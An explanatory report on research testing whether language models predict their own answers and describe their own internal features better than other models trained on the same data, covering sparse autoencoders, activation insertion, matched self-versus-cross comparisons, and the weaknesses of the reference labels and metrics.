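# Do language models explain their own internals better than other models trained on the same data?

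## What is being compared, and how can a model read its own activations?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, including large language models. Usually a researcher, often with the help of a second model, inspects a model's internal numbers and describes what they seem to do. Since 2024, several groups have instead trained a language model to answer questions about itself, such as what a certain internal signal represents, or whether its answer would change if one line of the prompt were removed. They then train a different model on the same questions and answers about the first model, and test both on questions that neither was trained on. If the first model does better, it may have some access to itself that the other model lacks. There could also be a less interesting explanation, and most of the debate in this literature is about which explanation is correct.

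### Tokens, activations and features

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps each token for a list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then go up through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that turns up in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, and each of its lists holds 4,096 numbers. A layer does not replace the list it receives; it computes an update and adds it on. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and part from a small network that works on each position separately. After layer $\ell$ the list at a given position is therefore

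$$h_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell,$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $u_k$ is the update from layer $k$. This running total is the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position.

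Suppose the input is a sentence about a flight from Tokyo. At the token "Tokyo", the activation has to represent that this is a name, that it names a city, and that the city is in Japan. Its 4,096 numbers do not divide neatly among these facts, and the same number may go up for several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. A direction $v$ is also a list of 4,096 numbers, and its strength in an activation $h$ is the dot product $\langle h, v\rangle$, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the strength is high on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" and close to zero on most other tokens, then $v$ is a feature, and "city names" is a fair description of it. The example comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the study that most directly addresses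 the question of this report.

To find many such directions at once, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as $h \approx Dz$. Each column of $D$ is one feature's direction, so the activation on "Tokyo" might consist of a large amount of "city names", a smaller amount of "Japan" and a few dozen others. Li and colleagues used a public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B with about 131,000 features per layer, 32 times the number of entries in an activation. These features are useful approximations, but Barez and colleagues warn that many may play no causal role in the model, and that some of what a model represents does not lie along straight directions.

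### Labelling a feature from outside

An SAE finds directions, called features, but doesn't label them, so researchers usually label them by looking at text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran SAEs over 10 million tokens and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then showed a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, forty 32-token snippets with the firing tokens marked and asked it for a short description. They put the cost at about $200 per million features.

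If the explainer sees only the snippets that activate the feature most strongly, its label tends to be specific and to miss the feature's weaker uses. With the city feature, for example, the top forty might all be capitals. A broader sample covers more of what the feature does, but it sometimes covers the strongest cases less well and can produce labels too vague to be useful.

The standard test of a label dates from 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the older GPT-2. A model receives the label and some text, and predicts how strongly the feature should fire on each token. The correlation between predicted and real activations is the simulator score. The label "city names" should score well on a travel article if the feature fires on cities.

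The explainer in this procedure works from a record of the feature's behaviour and never receives the vector $v$. In principle, any competent model could do the job. Researchers later used labels made this way, including wrong ones, as the target answers when training models to explain themselves.

### Putting a vector where a word should be

The alternative is to give the explainer the vector $v$ and no example text. The model converts a prompt such as "What does X mean at layer 12?" into a sequence of embeddings. Before the first layer runs, the researcher replaces the embedding at X with $v$. The layers then process $v$ as if it were a word, and the model generates an answer. For the city feature, the researcher hopes the answer is "city names".

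It is not obvious that this should work, because a direction from layer 12 is not the embedding of any word. It may work because every layer adds to the same running total, the residual stream, so a vector from one layer may still make sense at another. Li and colleagues found in early trials that explainers struggled with vectors from outside the residual stream, which fits this explanation.

Three pieces of work from 2024 tried the idea without training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) set out the general method of inserting an activation from one run into a run on another prompt and letting the model continue. When they took activations from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the descriptions went from a country in the United Kingdom at the lowest layers to Diana herself by layer six. They also inserted activations from a 7-billion-parameter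 model into a 13-billion-parameter model from the same family, which generally described them better than the smaller model did.

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) asked a model to summarise a message and inserted an activation in place of the message. The model can add material that was not in the activation. Given an activation for Mount Everest, it may write that the mountain is a popular tourist attraction, and the reader cannot tell whether the activation contained that information. To address this, they compared each word's probability with and without the insertion, and trusted the words whose probability rose.

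Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, applied the method to SAE features by asking the model "What is the meaning of the word X?" Their main difficulty was choosing how large to make the inserted vector, since a direction has no natural length and the answers depended heavily on the size chosen. Vectors that were too small produced contradictory explanations, and vectors that were too large produced empty ones, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The best size differed from feature to feature. The explanations also tended to reflect meaning rather than spelling. For a feature that fired on words beginning with "Char", the model gave definitions that suited "charity" and "charming".

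Part of the trouble is that an ordinary language model has never met a raw activation in the place of a word. Training can repair this, and it need not touch the model. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, froze the model and trained only an adapter, a small function that prepares the vector for insertion. The simplest good version was

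$$f(h) = \alpha h + b,$$

with one learned number $\alpha$ for the scale and one learned vector $b$. That is 4,097 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. The vector $b$ is the same for every feature, so it cannot hold anything about a particular one, and yet it accounted for roughly 85% of the gain in predicting the text of the labels. A good deal of what an explainer gains from training may thus be a general sense of the task and of how labels read, which any model could pick up.

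### The matched comparison

The more common approach is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a new task. Full fine-tuning can adjust all of the model's weights (its learned numbers). Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 addition requires training about 65,000 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

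A high score from a fine-tuned self-explainer shows that a model can learn to explain its own internals, but not that being the same model helped. To test that, researchers need to compare it with a different model trained on the same data. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced this comparison for a model's answers, and Li and colleagues extended it to internals. With model A as the target (the model to be explained), the comparison works as follows.

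1. Collect facts about A by some procedure that does not depend on A's own testimony. For features, these are pairs of a vector and a label, such as $v$ and "city names".
2. Set some of the facts aside. Li and colleagues held back 50 features per layer, 1,550 in all.
3. Fine-tune a copy of A on the remaining facts. This is the self-explainer. Training raises the probability that it gives to the correct explanation when it receives the question.
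4. Fine-tune a different model, B, on the same facts about A. This is the cross-trained explainer. If B's activations have a different length from A's, B also needs a projection, a learned linear map that converts A's vectors into B's format. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, works with lists of 8,192 numbers.
5. Test both on the facts set aside, and subtract.

The result is the self-advantage:

$$\text{self-advantage} = \text{score of A's copy on A} - \text{score of B on A}.$$

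The subtraction is meant to remove what a model can learn from the training examples alone. If the self-explainer had learned only patterns in those examples, B should have learned them too, especially if B is the larger and more capable model.

The facts can also concern a model's behaviour or the effects of intervening on it. Binder and colleagues asked, for instance, whether a model's reply to a given prompt would be an odd or an even number. Li and colleagues also asked the explainer to predict the results of interventions. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the target on "Paris is the capital of", replaces one activation with the matching one from "Rome is the capital of", and sees whether the answer changes from France to Italy. In input ablation, the experimenter deletes part of the prompt, such as a hint attached to a multiple-choice question, and sees whether the answer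 changes.

Li and colleagues expect to find support for the privileged access hypothesis. In their version, a model fine-tuned to describe its own computations will describe them "more accurately than other models" that had the same kind of training. This is a claim about scores, and it leaves open what causes the difference. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter test, in which the model must beat another that receives the same prompt and output text. In the essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li, the first author of the study on internals, adds that the other model should have equal computing resources.

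### How much "self" is in a self-explainer

In the feature experiments, the researcher takes $v$ from the SAE and gives it to both explainers. Neither model looks inward at its own state as it works, though the word "access" suggests this. If A's copy does better, the reason must be how its weights process a vector that came from those same weights. When the task is to predict answers, neither explainer receives any of A's activations. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model might internally run the computation that would produce its answer, then extract the property it was asked about.

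Fine-tuning makes "self-explanation" an even looser term. Li and colleagues freeze the target model and train a copy of it to give the explanations. Training changes the copy's weights, so by the end it is describing the model it used to be. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but argue that explanations of the original pretrained model are more useful. They also note that if the model being trained is the one being explained, its behaviour may shift as it learns, and the facts collected about it may stop being true and have to be measured repeatedly.

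Binder and colleagues instead dealt with this problem by first fine-tuning the target to predict its own answers, then training the outsider on the fine-tuned model's answers, which were also the answers used in the test. The target therefore predicts the same network that it is, and the outsider, if anything, gets slightly better training data. Pepper and colleagues' adapter avoids the problem because the model's weights never change. A self-advantage in the frozen-target design supports a narrower conclusion, that the target's own weights are a good starting point for training its explainer.

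Even that conclusion is uncertain, because a self-explainer could outperform other explainers for other reasons. It might be better at explaining any model, or its training examples might happen to suit it. It might also benefit from sharing internal representations or a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) with the target, or from being familiar with the style of the target's text.

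## Do models predict their own answers better than other models trained to predict them?

Researchers first used matched comparisons to test how well models predict answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues found that a model usually predicted its own replies to short prompts better than other models trained on the same examples did. Each prediction was a letter, a word or a yes or no, not an explanation. Earlier, in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found some evidence that a model judges what it knows more accurately than a second model fine-tuned on the same data does.

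This study tests only whether models can predict their own answers, so a model could do very well on it and still be unable to explain that one of its internal features stands for city names.

### A question about an answer the model has not given

The prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" has no correct answer, so the reply depends on the model. The researchers run the target model at temperature 0, so it always picks the most likely next token, and it replies "Togo". In a separate conversation, with no record of the first, they ask the model to suppose it had received this prompt and give the second character of its response. The right answer is "o", though it would be "e" for a model that would have replied "Kenya".

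The model has to reply without reasoning in writing first. Otherwise it would write "Togo" and read off the letter, which is much easier. The researchers also avoid asking simply what the response would be, because the model could then ignore the hypothetical wording and answer the original prompt. When asked for the second character, the model has to work out both the answer and that character before it writes anything.

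Other questions were about the response's first or third character, its first few words, whether it would start with a vowel, whether a number would be even, and whether a multiple-choice answer would be one of two given options. Some were about the content of a choice, such as whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking option.

The training set had about 30,000 examples from six datasets: unfinished Wikipedia sentences, sequences of countries, sequences of colours, school science questions, and dilemmas about wealth and about power. The test used six other datasets, including story sentences, sequences of animals, exam questions and dilemmas about survival, so a model could not pass by memorising its usual answers to the training questions, such as "Togo".

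A self-explainer could still pass by guessing common answers. "Togo", "Honduras" and "Portugal" all have "o" as their second letter, so "o" is a good guess for almost any model. Binder and colleagues therefore compared each score with a baseline that always gives the target's most common answer to that type of question. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" scores 80%, so a self-explainer has to score higher than that to show that it can predict which particular answers will be even.

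Before training, the models were roughly at this baseline. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and the older GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Some of this gain probably came from refusing less often, since untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the researchers counted refusals as errors. The averages also combine very different tasks. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether its answer would be among the given options 92% of the time, but it correctly predicted the third word of its response only 9% of the time.

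### Why the comparison has to run both ways

Llama 70B correctly predicted 48.5% of its own answers, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted 31.8% of them. Llama led by 16.7 points even though GPT-4o is generally more capable and had slightly better training data, since it learned from the already fine-tuned Llama.

Llama might have won only because it is better at this task or responds better to this kind of fine-tuning, in which case it would also beat GPT-4o at predicting a third model. To test this, the researchers swapped the roles. With GPT-4o as the target, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%, a self-advantage of 12.8 points.

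A simplified model shows what the swap achieves. Suppose that an explainer's score is the sum of its general skill $a$, the ease of predicting the target, and a bonus $b$ that it receives only when it is predicting itself. The ease of the target cancels when two explainers predict the same model, which leaves

$$16.7 = a_{\text{Llama}} - a_{\text{GPT-4o}} + b, \qquad 12.8 = a_{\text{GPT-4o}} - a_{\text{Llama}} + b.$$

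Adding the two equations also cancels skill and gives $b \approx 14.8$. On these assumptions, Llama is about 2 points better at the task in general, and nearly all of its lead comes from predicting itself. But the bonus includes any advantage of being the same model, so it may not be introspection, and *Looking Inward* cannot show whether it is. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the related objection that such a lead may reflect differences in the two models' training or built-in biases.

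In Binder, Chua, Korbak and colleagues' *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* (2024), GPT-3.5 led by only 0.8 points when it predicted itself, but it may get some benefit from predicting itself and lose nearly all of it by being bad at the task. When GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4o, it scored about 32%, some 18 points below GPT-4o's score when predicting itself. The same arithmetic, averaging the two leads, suggests a bonus of roughly 9 points for self-prediction. In comments on a post about the study, one of the researchers reports that GPT-3.5 can reproduce its own answers fairly well but struggles to extract a property from them.

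### More data, different wording and calibration

To test whether a cross-trained explainer would catch up if it saw more examples, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on between 1,000 and 30,000 of Llama's answers. Its accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.2% at 10,000 examples and was 35.1% at 30,000. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 also levelled off, at 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy.

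In the main experiment, GPT-4o scores 31.8% when predicting Llama with the same number of examples, about three points less than in this run. Llama's lead is therefore 13 or 17 points, depending on the run. The exact figures are uncertain, but the lead is large in both. The curve also gives little evidence about whether more varied prompts would help GPT-4o more than a larger number of them.

The wording of the training questions could also have misled the cross-trained explainer, because they ask about "your response" even when the response belongs to another model. The researchers retrained GPT-4o to predict GPT-4 with questions that referred to "another model" instead. Its accuracy went from 34.9% to 35.7%, still far below GPT-4's 48.6% accuracy at predicting itself.

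They also tested how well the explainers predicted the probability of each answer. Suppose a model prompted for an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated explainer should assign a probability of 70% to "a" as the second character and 30% to "e". The researchers sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts at temperature 1, at which the model chooses tokens in proportion to their probability. They sorted the possible outcomes into bins by their real probability and calculated the average gap between real and predicted probabilities across the bins, so a lower number is better.

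On animal sequences, with the second character as the property, Llama's error in predicting itself was 8.7 percentage points. The error for GPT-4o predicting Llama was 21.3, hardly better than the 23.0 of an untrained Llama. This is more surprising than the accuracy result, because the training examples contained only the target's single most likely answer to each prompt and no information about the alternatives. The lead was not universal, though, as the errors for four properties show:

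| Property of the answer | GPT-4o on itself | Llama on GPT-4o | Llama on itself | GPT-4o on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 6.2 | 22.7 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Second character | 12.5 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Among given options | 11.9 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 17.0 |
| Fits a described stance, such as wealth-seeking | 6.9 | 42.4 | 25.3 | 19.5 |

GPT-4o was better calibrated about its own answers than Llama was about GPT-4o's on all four questions. Llama was clearly better calibrated about its own answers than GPT-4o was on the first word and second character, and slightly better on the options, but it was worse on the stance of its choices. This exception matters because questions about stance are closest to what people would want from a self-report.

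### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call self-simulation. Suppose a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". Its earlier layers may compute the continuation it would have given, "Fuji", the same way they would if it were continuing the text. Its later layers may then extract the second character, "u", which is all the model writes.

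This would explain the self-advantage without assuming that the model stores knowledge about itself. Llama's weights already contain the computation that produces Llama's answers, so training only has to teach it to apply one more step to the result. GPT-4o lacks that computation, so it can either start from its own answer, which will often be a different country or animal, or rely on patterns it learned from the examples.

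Comparing each trained model's predictions with the answers of all the other models gives some support to the idea that a cross-trained explainer also starts from its own answer. After GPT-4o was trained on Llama's answers, its predictions matched Llama's answers about 32% of the time and its own about 42%. After Llama was trained on GPT-4o's answers, its predictions matched GPT-4o's answers about 37% of the time and its own about 45%. Starting from its own answer would also explain why more of Llama's data did not help GPT-4o beyond a certain point.

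Self-simulation also fits the failures. A language model produces a response one token at a time, and feeds each token back in before it computes the next. The start of the response is available after one pass through the layers, but the third word normally depends on the first two, which the model has not written. A model that must reply immediately would have to simulate several passes within one. Accuracy does fall steeply along the response:

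| Trained model predicting itself | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 15.1% | 8.6% |
| Llama 70B | 67.3% | 12.2% | 6.1% |

Models were even worse at predicting their longer responses. In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict the name of the main character in a 500-word story, the length of an explanation, or whether a film review would be positive. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer, and they also failed to predict whether a hint or a doubtful follow-up would sway them. The researchers left such questions out of the main comparison, reasoning that they can't measure a self-advantage on a property that no model can predict. The headline scores therefore cover only properties that models had some chance of predicting.

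This evidence does not prove that the models simulate themselves. Later words would be harder to predict by almost any method, because the response could have gone in more directions by then. A more direct test would be to look for a representation of "Fuji" in the middle layers of an open model such as Llama, but the study collected only behavioural evidence.

### Is simulating an answer a form of self-knowledge?

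Some readers of the post thought the result was close to trivial. One compared it to splitting a dataset in half at random and fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each half. The two linear models may well agree with each other more than with the logistic ones, but that would not show that linear regression is introspective. Another reader, Thane, argued that fine-tuning merely teaches the model to ignore the words "if you were asked". The question then becomes "What is the third letter of the next country in this list?", which takes ordinary two-step reasoning, like naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton".

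The researchers agreed that the hypothetical wording hardly matters and that the reasoning has two steps. But they replied that any capable model can work out the answer to the president question from its training data, while the next country in an arbitrary list depends on which model is answering. GPT-4o could not work out Llama's choice even after training on thousands of Llama's answers. The researchers also argued that the task cannot be a mere rephrasing, because models do poorly on these questions before fine-tuning. That poor performance is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because models that had not been fine-tuned often refused to answer, and partly because Thane's point was that fine-tuning teaches the rephrasing.

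*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the objection more precise by arguing that a model can simulate itself without representing its own states. The model computes an answer and reads a property off it, which does give it a fact that an outsider cannot recover from the prompt. This still counts as introspection under the definition in *Looking Inward*, which only requires that a stronger model with the same training data cannot report the fact. The two sides mostly agree about what the model might be doing, but disagree about whether to call it introspection.

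The evidence so far is that training a model to predict its own answers mostly does not help it with other questions about itself. It should help if the training gives the model general knowledge of itself. Binder and colleagues tested their trained GPT-4o on a benchmark of situational awareness, which measures what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. It scored 0.48 overall, against 0.49 for a control model that they had fine-tuned on similar tasks without self-prediction. It was clearly ahead only on the part that asks a model to predict its own tokens, where it scored 0.41 against 0.26.

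Two years later, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) ran a larger test, giving four newer models the same kind of training, again with 30,000 examples. Accuracy on held-out categories rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-30B, with smaller gains for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These scores compare each model before and after training, not with another model trained to predict its answers, so they do not measure a self-advantage.

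Blandfort and Pawar then asked the trained models about their general tendencies, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. The average correlation between predicted and actual behavior went from 0.18 before training to 0.19 after for Llama, and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the second letter of a reply depends on information already in the activations as the model processes the prompt, so fine-tuning only has to connect that information to the output. The rate at which a model gives in across hundreds of conversations is not present in any single pass, and simulating one reply would not reveal it.

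## Do models describe their own features better than other models do?

The self-explainer is also better at describing a model's features. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. On features held out of training, Llama's descriptions matched the reference labels somewhat better than Qwen's, scoring 76.2 out of 100 against 70.3. Llama's lead was much larger on kinds of vector that were not in the training data.

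Both results call for some caution. Another language model wrote the reference labels, and many of them are poor. Qwen's very low scores on the unfamiliar vectors may also be due more to how the vectors were supplied than to its ability to interpret them.

### How the two explainers learn

The features come from Llama Scope, the public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, and the labels come from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their descriptions. Neuronpedia had nothing for layer 3, so the 1,550 test features come from 31 of the 32 layers.

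In training, each explainer receives a prompt that contains the layer number and has the feature's direction $v$ in place of a word. The wording of the prompt varies, and some versions are unfinished sentences that the explainer has to complete, such as "At layer 12, $v$ encodes".

Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\left[\log p(y \mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell)\right],$$

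where $y$ is the Neuronpedia label, $\ell$ is the layer, and $p$ is the probability that the explainer gives to that label. $\Pi_\ell$ is the projection, for explainers that use one. A model writes a label token by token, so $p$ is a product. If the label is "city names", and the explainer gives "city" a probability of 0.5 and then "names" a probability of 0.8, the whole label gets 0.4 and the loss is $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$.

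The loss falls only when the explainer gets closer to the label's exact words, so an equally accurate description of the feature, such as "names of cities," doesn't lower it. Some of what both models learn is therefore how Neuronpedia's labels are usually worded.

The Llama explainer receives the vector unchanged. For the Qwen explainer, Li and colleagues added a separate projection for each of the target's layers, initialized randomly and trained with the rest of the model. Their stated reason is that the two models' activations differ in length, although they list 4,096 numbers for both. Some conversion could still be useful, since there is no reason for the 200th number in a Llama activation to mean the same thing as the 200th number in a Qwen activation. But Qwen has to learn that conversion from the labelled features while also learning the task, and Llama doesn't.

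### Comparing a description with a label

The first metric is a rating by another model, GPT-4.1-mini. This judge reads the explainer's description and the Neuronpedia label, and rates how similar they are from 1 to 5. With $N$ test features and ratings $r_i$, the score out of 100 is

$$\text{judge score} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i - 1}{4}.$$

In one worked example in the judge's instructions, "Mentions of dogs and cats" gets a 2, worth 25 points, when the label is "references to farm animals". In another, "Mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" gets a 4, worth 75 points, when the label is "references to music". The judge is also told to choose 5 if it can't decide between 4 and 5.

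The judge is prompted to assess whether the description is accurate about when the feature activates, but it cannot check this because it sees only two short phrases and none of the text on which the feature fires. An explainer therefore scores 100 for reproducing a wrong label and may score 0 for correcting it.

### Comparing a description with the activations

The second metric is the simulator score, which does not use the label. It measures how well a simulator model can predict the feature's real activations from the explainer's description, averaged over passages of text:

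$$\text{simulator score} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\ \sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}\right].$$

Here $x$ is a passage, $a_t = \langle h_t, v\rangle$ is the real strength at token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the predicted strength, and a bar marks an average over the passage.

Take the four-token text "From Tokyo to Paris" and two possible descriptions of the city feature, with invented numbers:

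| | From | Tokyo | to | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real strength | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "city names" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Predicted from "cities in Japan" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The real strengths average 4, and they differ from that average by −4, 2, −4 and 6. The predictions from "city names" also average 4, and they differ from that average by −4, 4, −4 and 4. Multiplying the two differences for each token and adding the products gives 16 + 8 + 16 + 24 = 64. The squared differences add up to 72 for the real strengths and 64 for the predictions, so the correlation is $64/\sqrt{72 \times 64} \approx 0.94$. The same calculation for "cities in Japan" gives $20/\sqrt{72 \times 75} \approx 0.27$, because that description misses Paris. Li and colleagues multiply these correlations by 100, so the two descriptions would score 94 and 27.

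Doubling every prediction, or adding 3 to each, would leave the score unchanged. This is useful because the real strengths have no fixed scale, but the simulator's predictions do. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, developed the kind of simulator that Li's team used. They fine-tuned a Llama model to read a description and a text and output a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token.

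A high simulator score doesn't guarantee a precise description. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it is right whenever the feature fires, and its predictions can still correlate well with the real activations. Choi and colleagues add randomly chosen passages to their test partly to make broad descriptions score lower. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which introduced this kind of scoring in 2023, also warns that a description that predicts activations well may fail on unfamiliar text, because it only captures a correlation.

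The choice of simulator could also matter. The simulator used for scoring in this study started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to the model card from Transluce, the research organisation where several members of Li's team work. It is therefore closely related to the self-explainer and might make better use of descriptions written by a Llama model. The OpenAI judge provides a check on this for the held-out features, but not for the other vectors, which have no labels.

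### The lead on held-out features is small

Li and colleagues compared the self-explainer with two simpler methods as well as with Qwen. The first, a nearest-neighbour lookup, gives a new feature the label of the training feature whose vector has the largest dot product with the new feature's vector. For example, a new feature for Japanese cities might get the label "city names". One version of the lookup searches all layers, and the other searches only the new feature's layer. The second method, SelfIE, uses Llama without training it to explain features and takes the best of five attempts.

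They tested every method on the held-out features and on two other kinds of vector, full activations and activation differences. Full activations come from ordinary web text and contain many features at once. Activation differences come from pairs of prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what the prompts share and leaves what distinguishes Paris from Rome. For both kinds, the simulator score measures how well a description predicts which tokens' activations point in the same direction as the vector.

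| Method | Held-out features, judge | Held-out features, simulator | Full activations, simulator | Activation differences, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained (self-explainer) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Nearest neighbour, all layers | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, same layer | 53.9 | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
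| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

Llama's explanations of its own held-out features score higher than Qwen's explanations of the same features, by 5.9 points with the judge and 4.5 with the simulator. One step on the judge's scale is worth 25 points, so a 5.9-point lead is equivalent to Llama being rated one step higher on about 24 of every 100 features and the same on the rest. Each judge score has a standard error of 0.9, so that lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama also leads on both metrics even though they have different weaknesses.

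Qwen also learned a great deal about Llama's features. It beat the lookup by 11.8 points when scored by the judge, so it was doing more than recalling the label of the most similar feature. With the same labelled examples, Llama beat the lookup by 17.7 points, so Qwen's improvement was two-thirds of Llama's. The gap between them was wider when both had fewer examples to learn from.

The ranking of the simpler methods depends on the metric. The lookup does far better than untrained Llama with the judge, 58.5 to 40.1, but slightly worse with the simulator, 33.7 to 36.4. A likely reason is that the lookup returns real Neuronpedia labels, which match the style of other Neuronpedia labels, while untrained Llama writes something closer to a dictionary definition. If so, part of the self-explainer's 36-point improvement over its untrained version comes from imitating that style better, which fits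 Pepper and colleagues' finding about the single vector that accounted for most of their adapter's gain. Style is a poor explanation for the self-explainer's lead over Qwen, though, because Qwen was trained on the same labels.

Other explanations remain possible. The main experiment has only one target, so it can't control for general skill by swapping the models' roles, as Binder and colleagues did, although the researchers also ran a version with Google's Gemma 2 as the target. The best explainer also didn't have to be the target itself, since the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 with the judge.

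### The lead on unfamiliar vectors is large

On full activations, the self-explainer scored 49.7 and Qwen scored 21.1, a lead of 28.6 points. On activation differences, the lead was 19.7 points. These leads look like much stronger evidence for privileged access than the result on held-out features.

But Qwen did worse here than lookups, which compare lists of numbers and copy out a label without explaining anything. The all-layer lookup scored 38.9 on full activations. On activation differences, the same-layer lookup scored 28.6, more than twice Qwen's score and only 3.4 points below the self-explainer's. So Qwen's training on SAE features seems to have transferred badly to these vectors, and much of Llama's lead comes from that failure.

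Untrained Llama also beat trained Qwen on full activations, by 43.3 to 21.1. That difference accounts for 22.2 points of trained Llama's 28.6-point lead over trained Qwen, so most of the lead was there before Llama was trained to explain anything. Training added the remaining 6.4. Llama can apparently make some sense of its own activations when they are inserted in place of a word, as the earlier work on SelfIE suggested. This ability carries over from one kind of vector to another because it didn't come from labelled features.

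This could be privileged access in the narrow sense that Llama's weights handle their own vectors well. It could also be a problem with Qwen's projection. The projection was trained only on single features, so it may not work for full activations, which combine many features.

Pepper and colleagues found something similar without involving a second model. They trained two adapters for the frozen Llama on activations from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a Wikipedia topic. One was an unrestricted linear map with 16.8 million numbers, which has the same form as a projection apart from an added constant vector. The other, simpler adapter had only one scale and one added vector. The unrestricted map was better on new Wikipedia topics but worse on SAE features, which neither adapter was trained on. Text generated from its descriptions activated the feature 22.1% of the time, compared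 with 39.3% for the simpler adapter. The same model read the vectors in both cases, so the adapter alone caused the difference.

Qwen's case differs somewhat because its other weights were being trained at the same time. Still, a flexible map trained on one kind of vector can do badly on another, even when the target model is its own explainer. Li and colleagues also have evidence that the projection matters. Fitting one to ordinary activations in advance more than doubled the score on full activations for Llama-3.1-70B, another explainer that is not the target model. We don't know how Qwen would do with a projection fitted this way, so for now the small lead on held-out features is the fairer measure of what being the same model adds, because both explainers were trained on that kind of vector.

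### Many of the reference labels are wrong

An external explainer, a language model that worked from example texts, wrote the Neuronpedia labels. The self-explainer therefore learned to describe itself from another model's labels, and the judge measured how closely its descriptions agreed with those labels.

These labels can be nearly useless. Pepper and colleagues describe a feature from a different set of SAEs that shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with dozens of other features. When they had a model write texts to match the label, only 2% activated the feature. Their own method described the feature as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and every text written to match that description activated it. They chose this example because it was striking, but it shows how a judge relying on such a label could mark a correct answer wrong.

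To find out how often this happened, Li and colleagues examined 100 of the self-explainer's descriptions that the judge had scored 0. They put the causes at roughly:

| Cause of the zero score | Share |
|---|---|
| The Neuronpedia label was wrong, noisy or ambiguous | 43.5% |
| The explainer was wrong | 27% |
| The feature fires too rarely to describe easily | 18% |
| The judge missed a match | 11% |

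Neuronpedia wrongly labelled one feature as technical terms about computational or algorithmic processes. The feature fired on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The explainer correctly described it as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", but scored 0.

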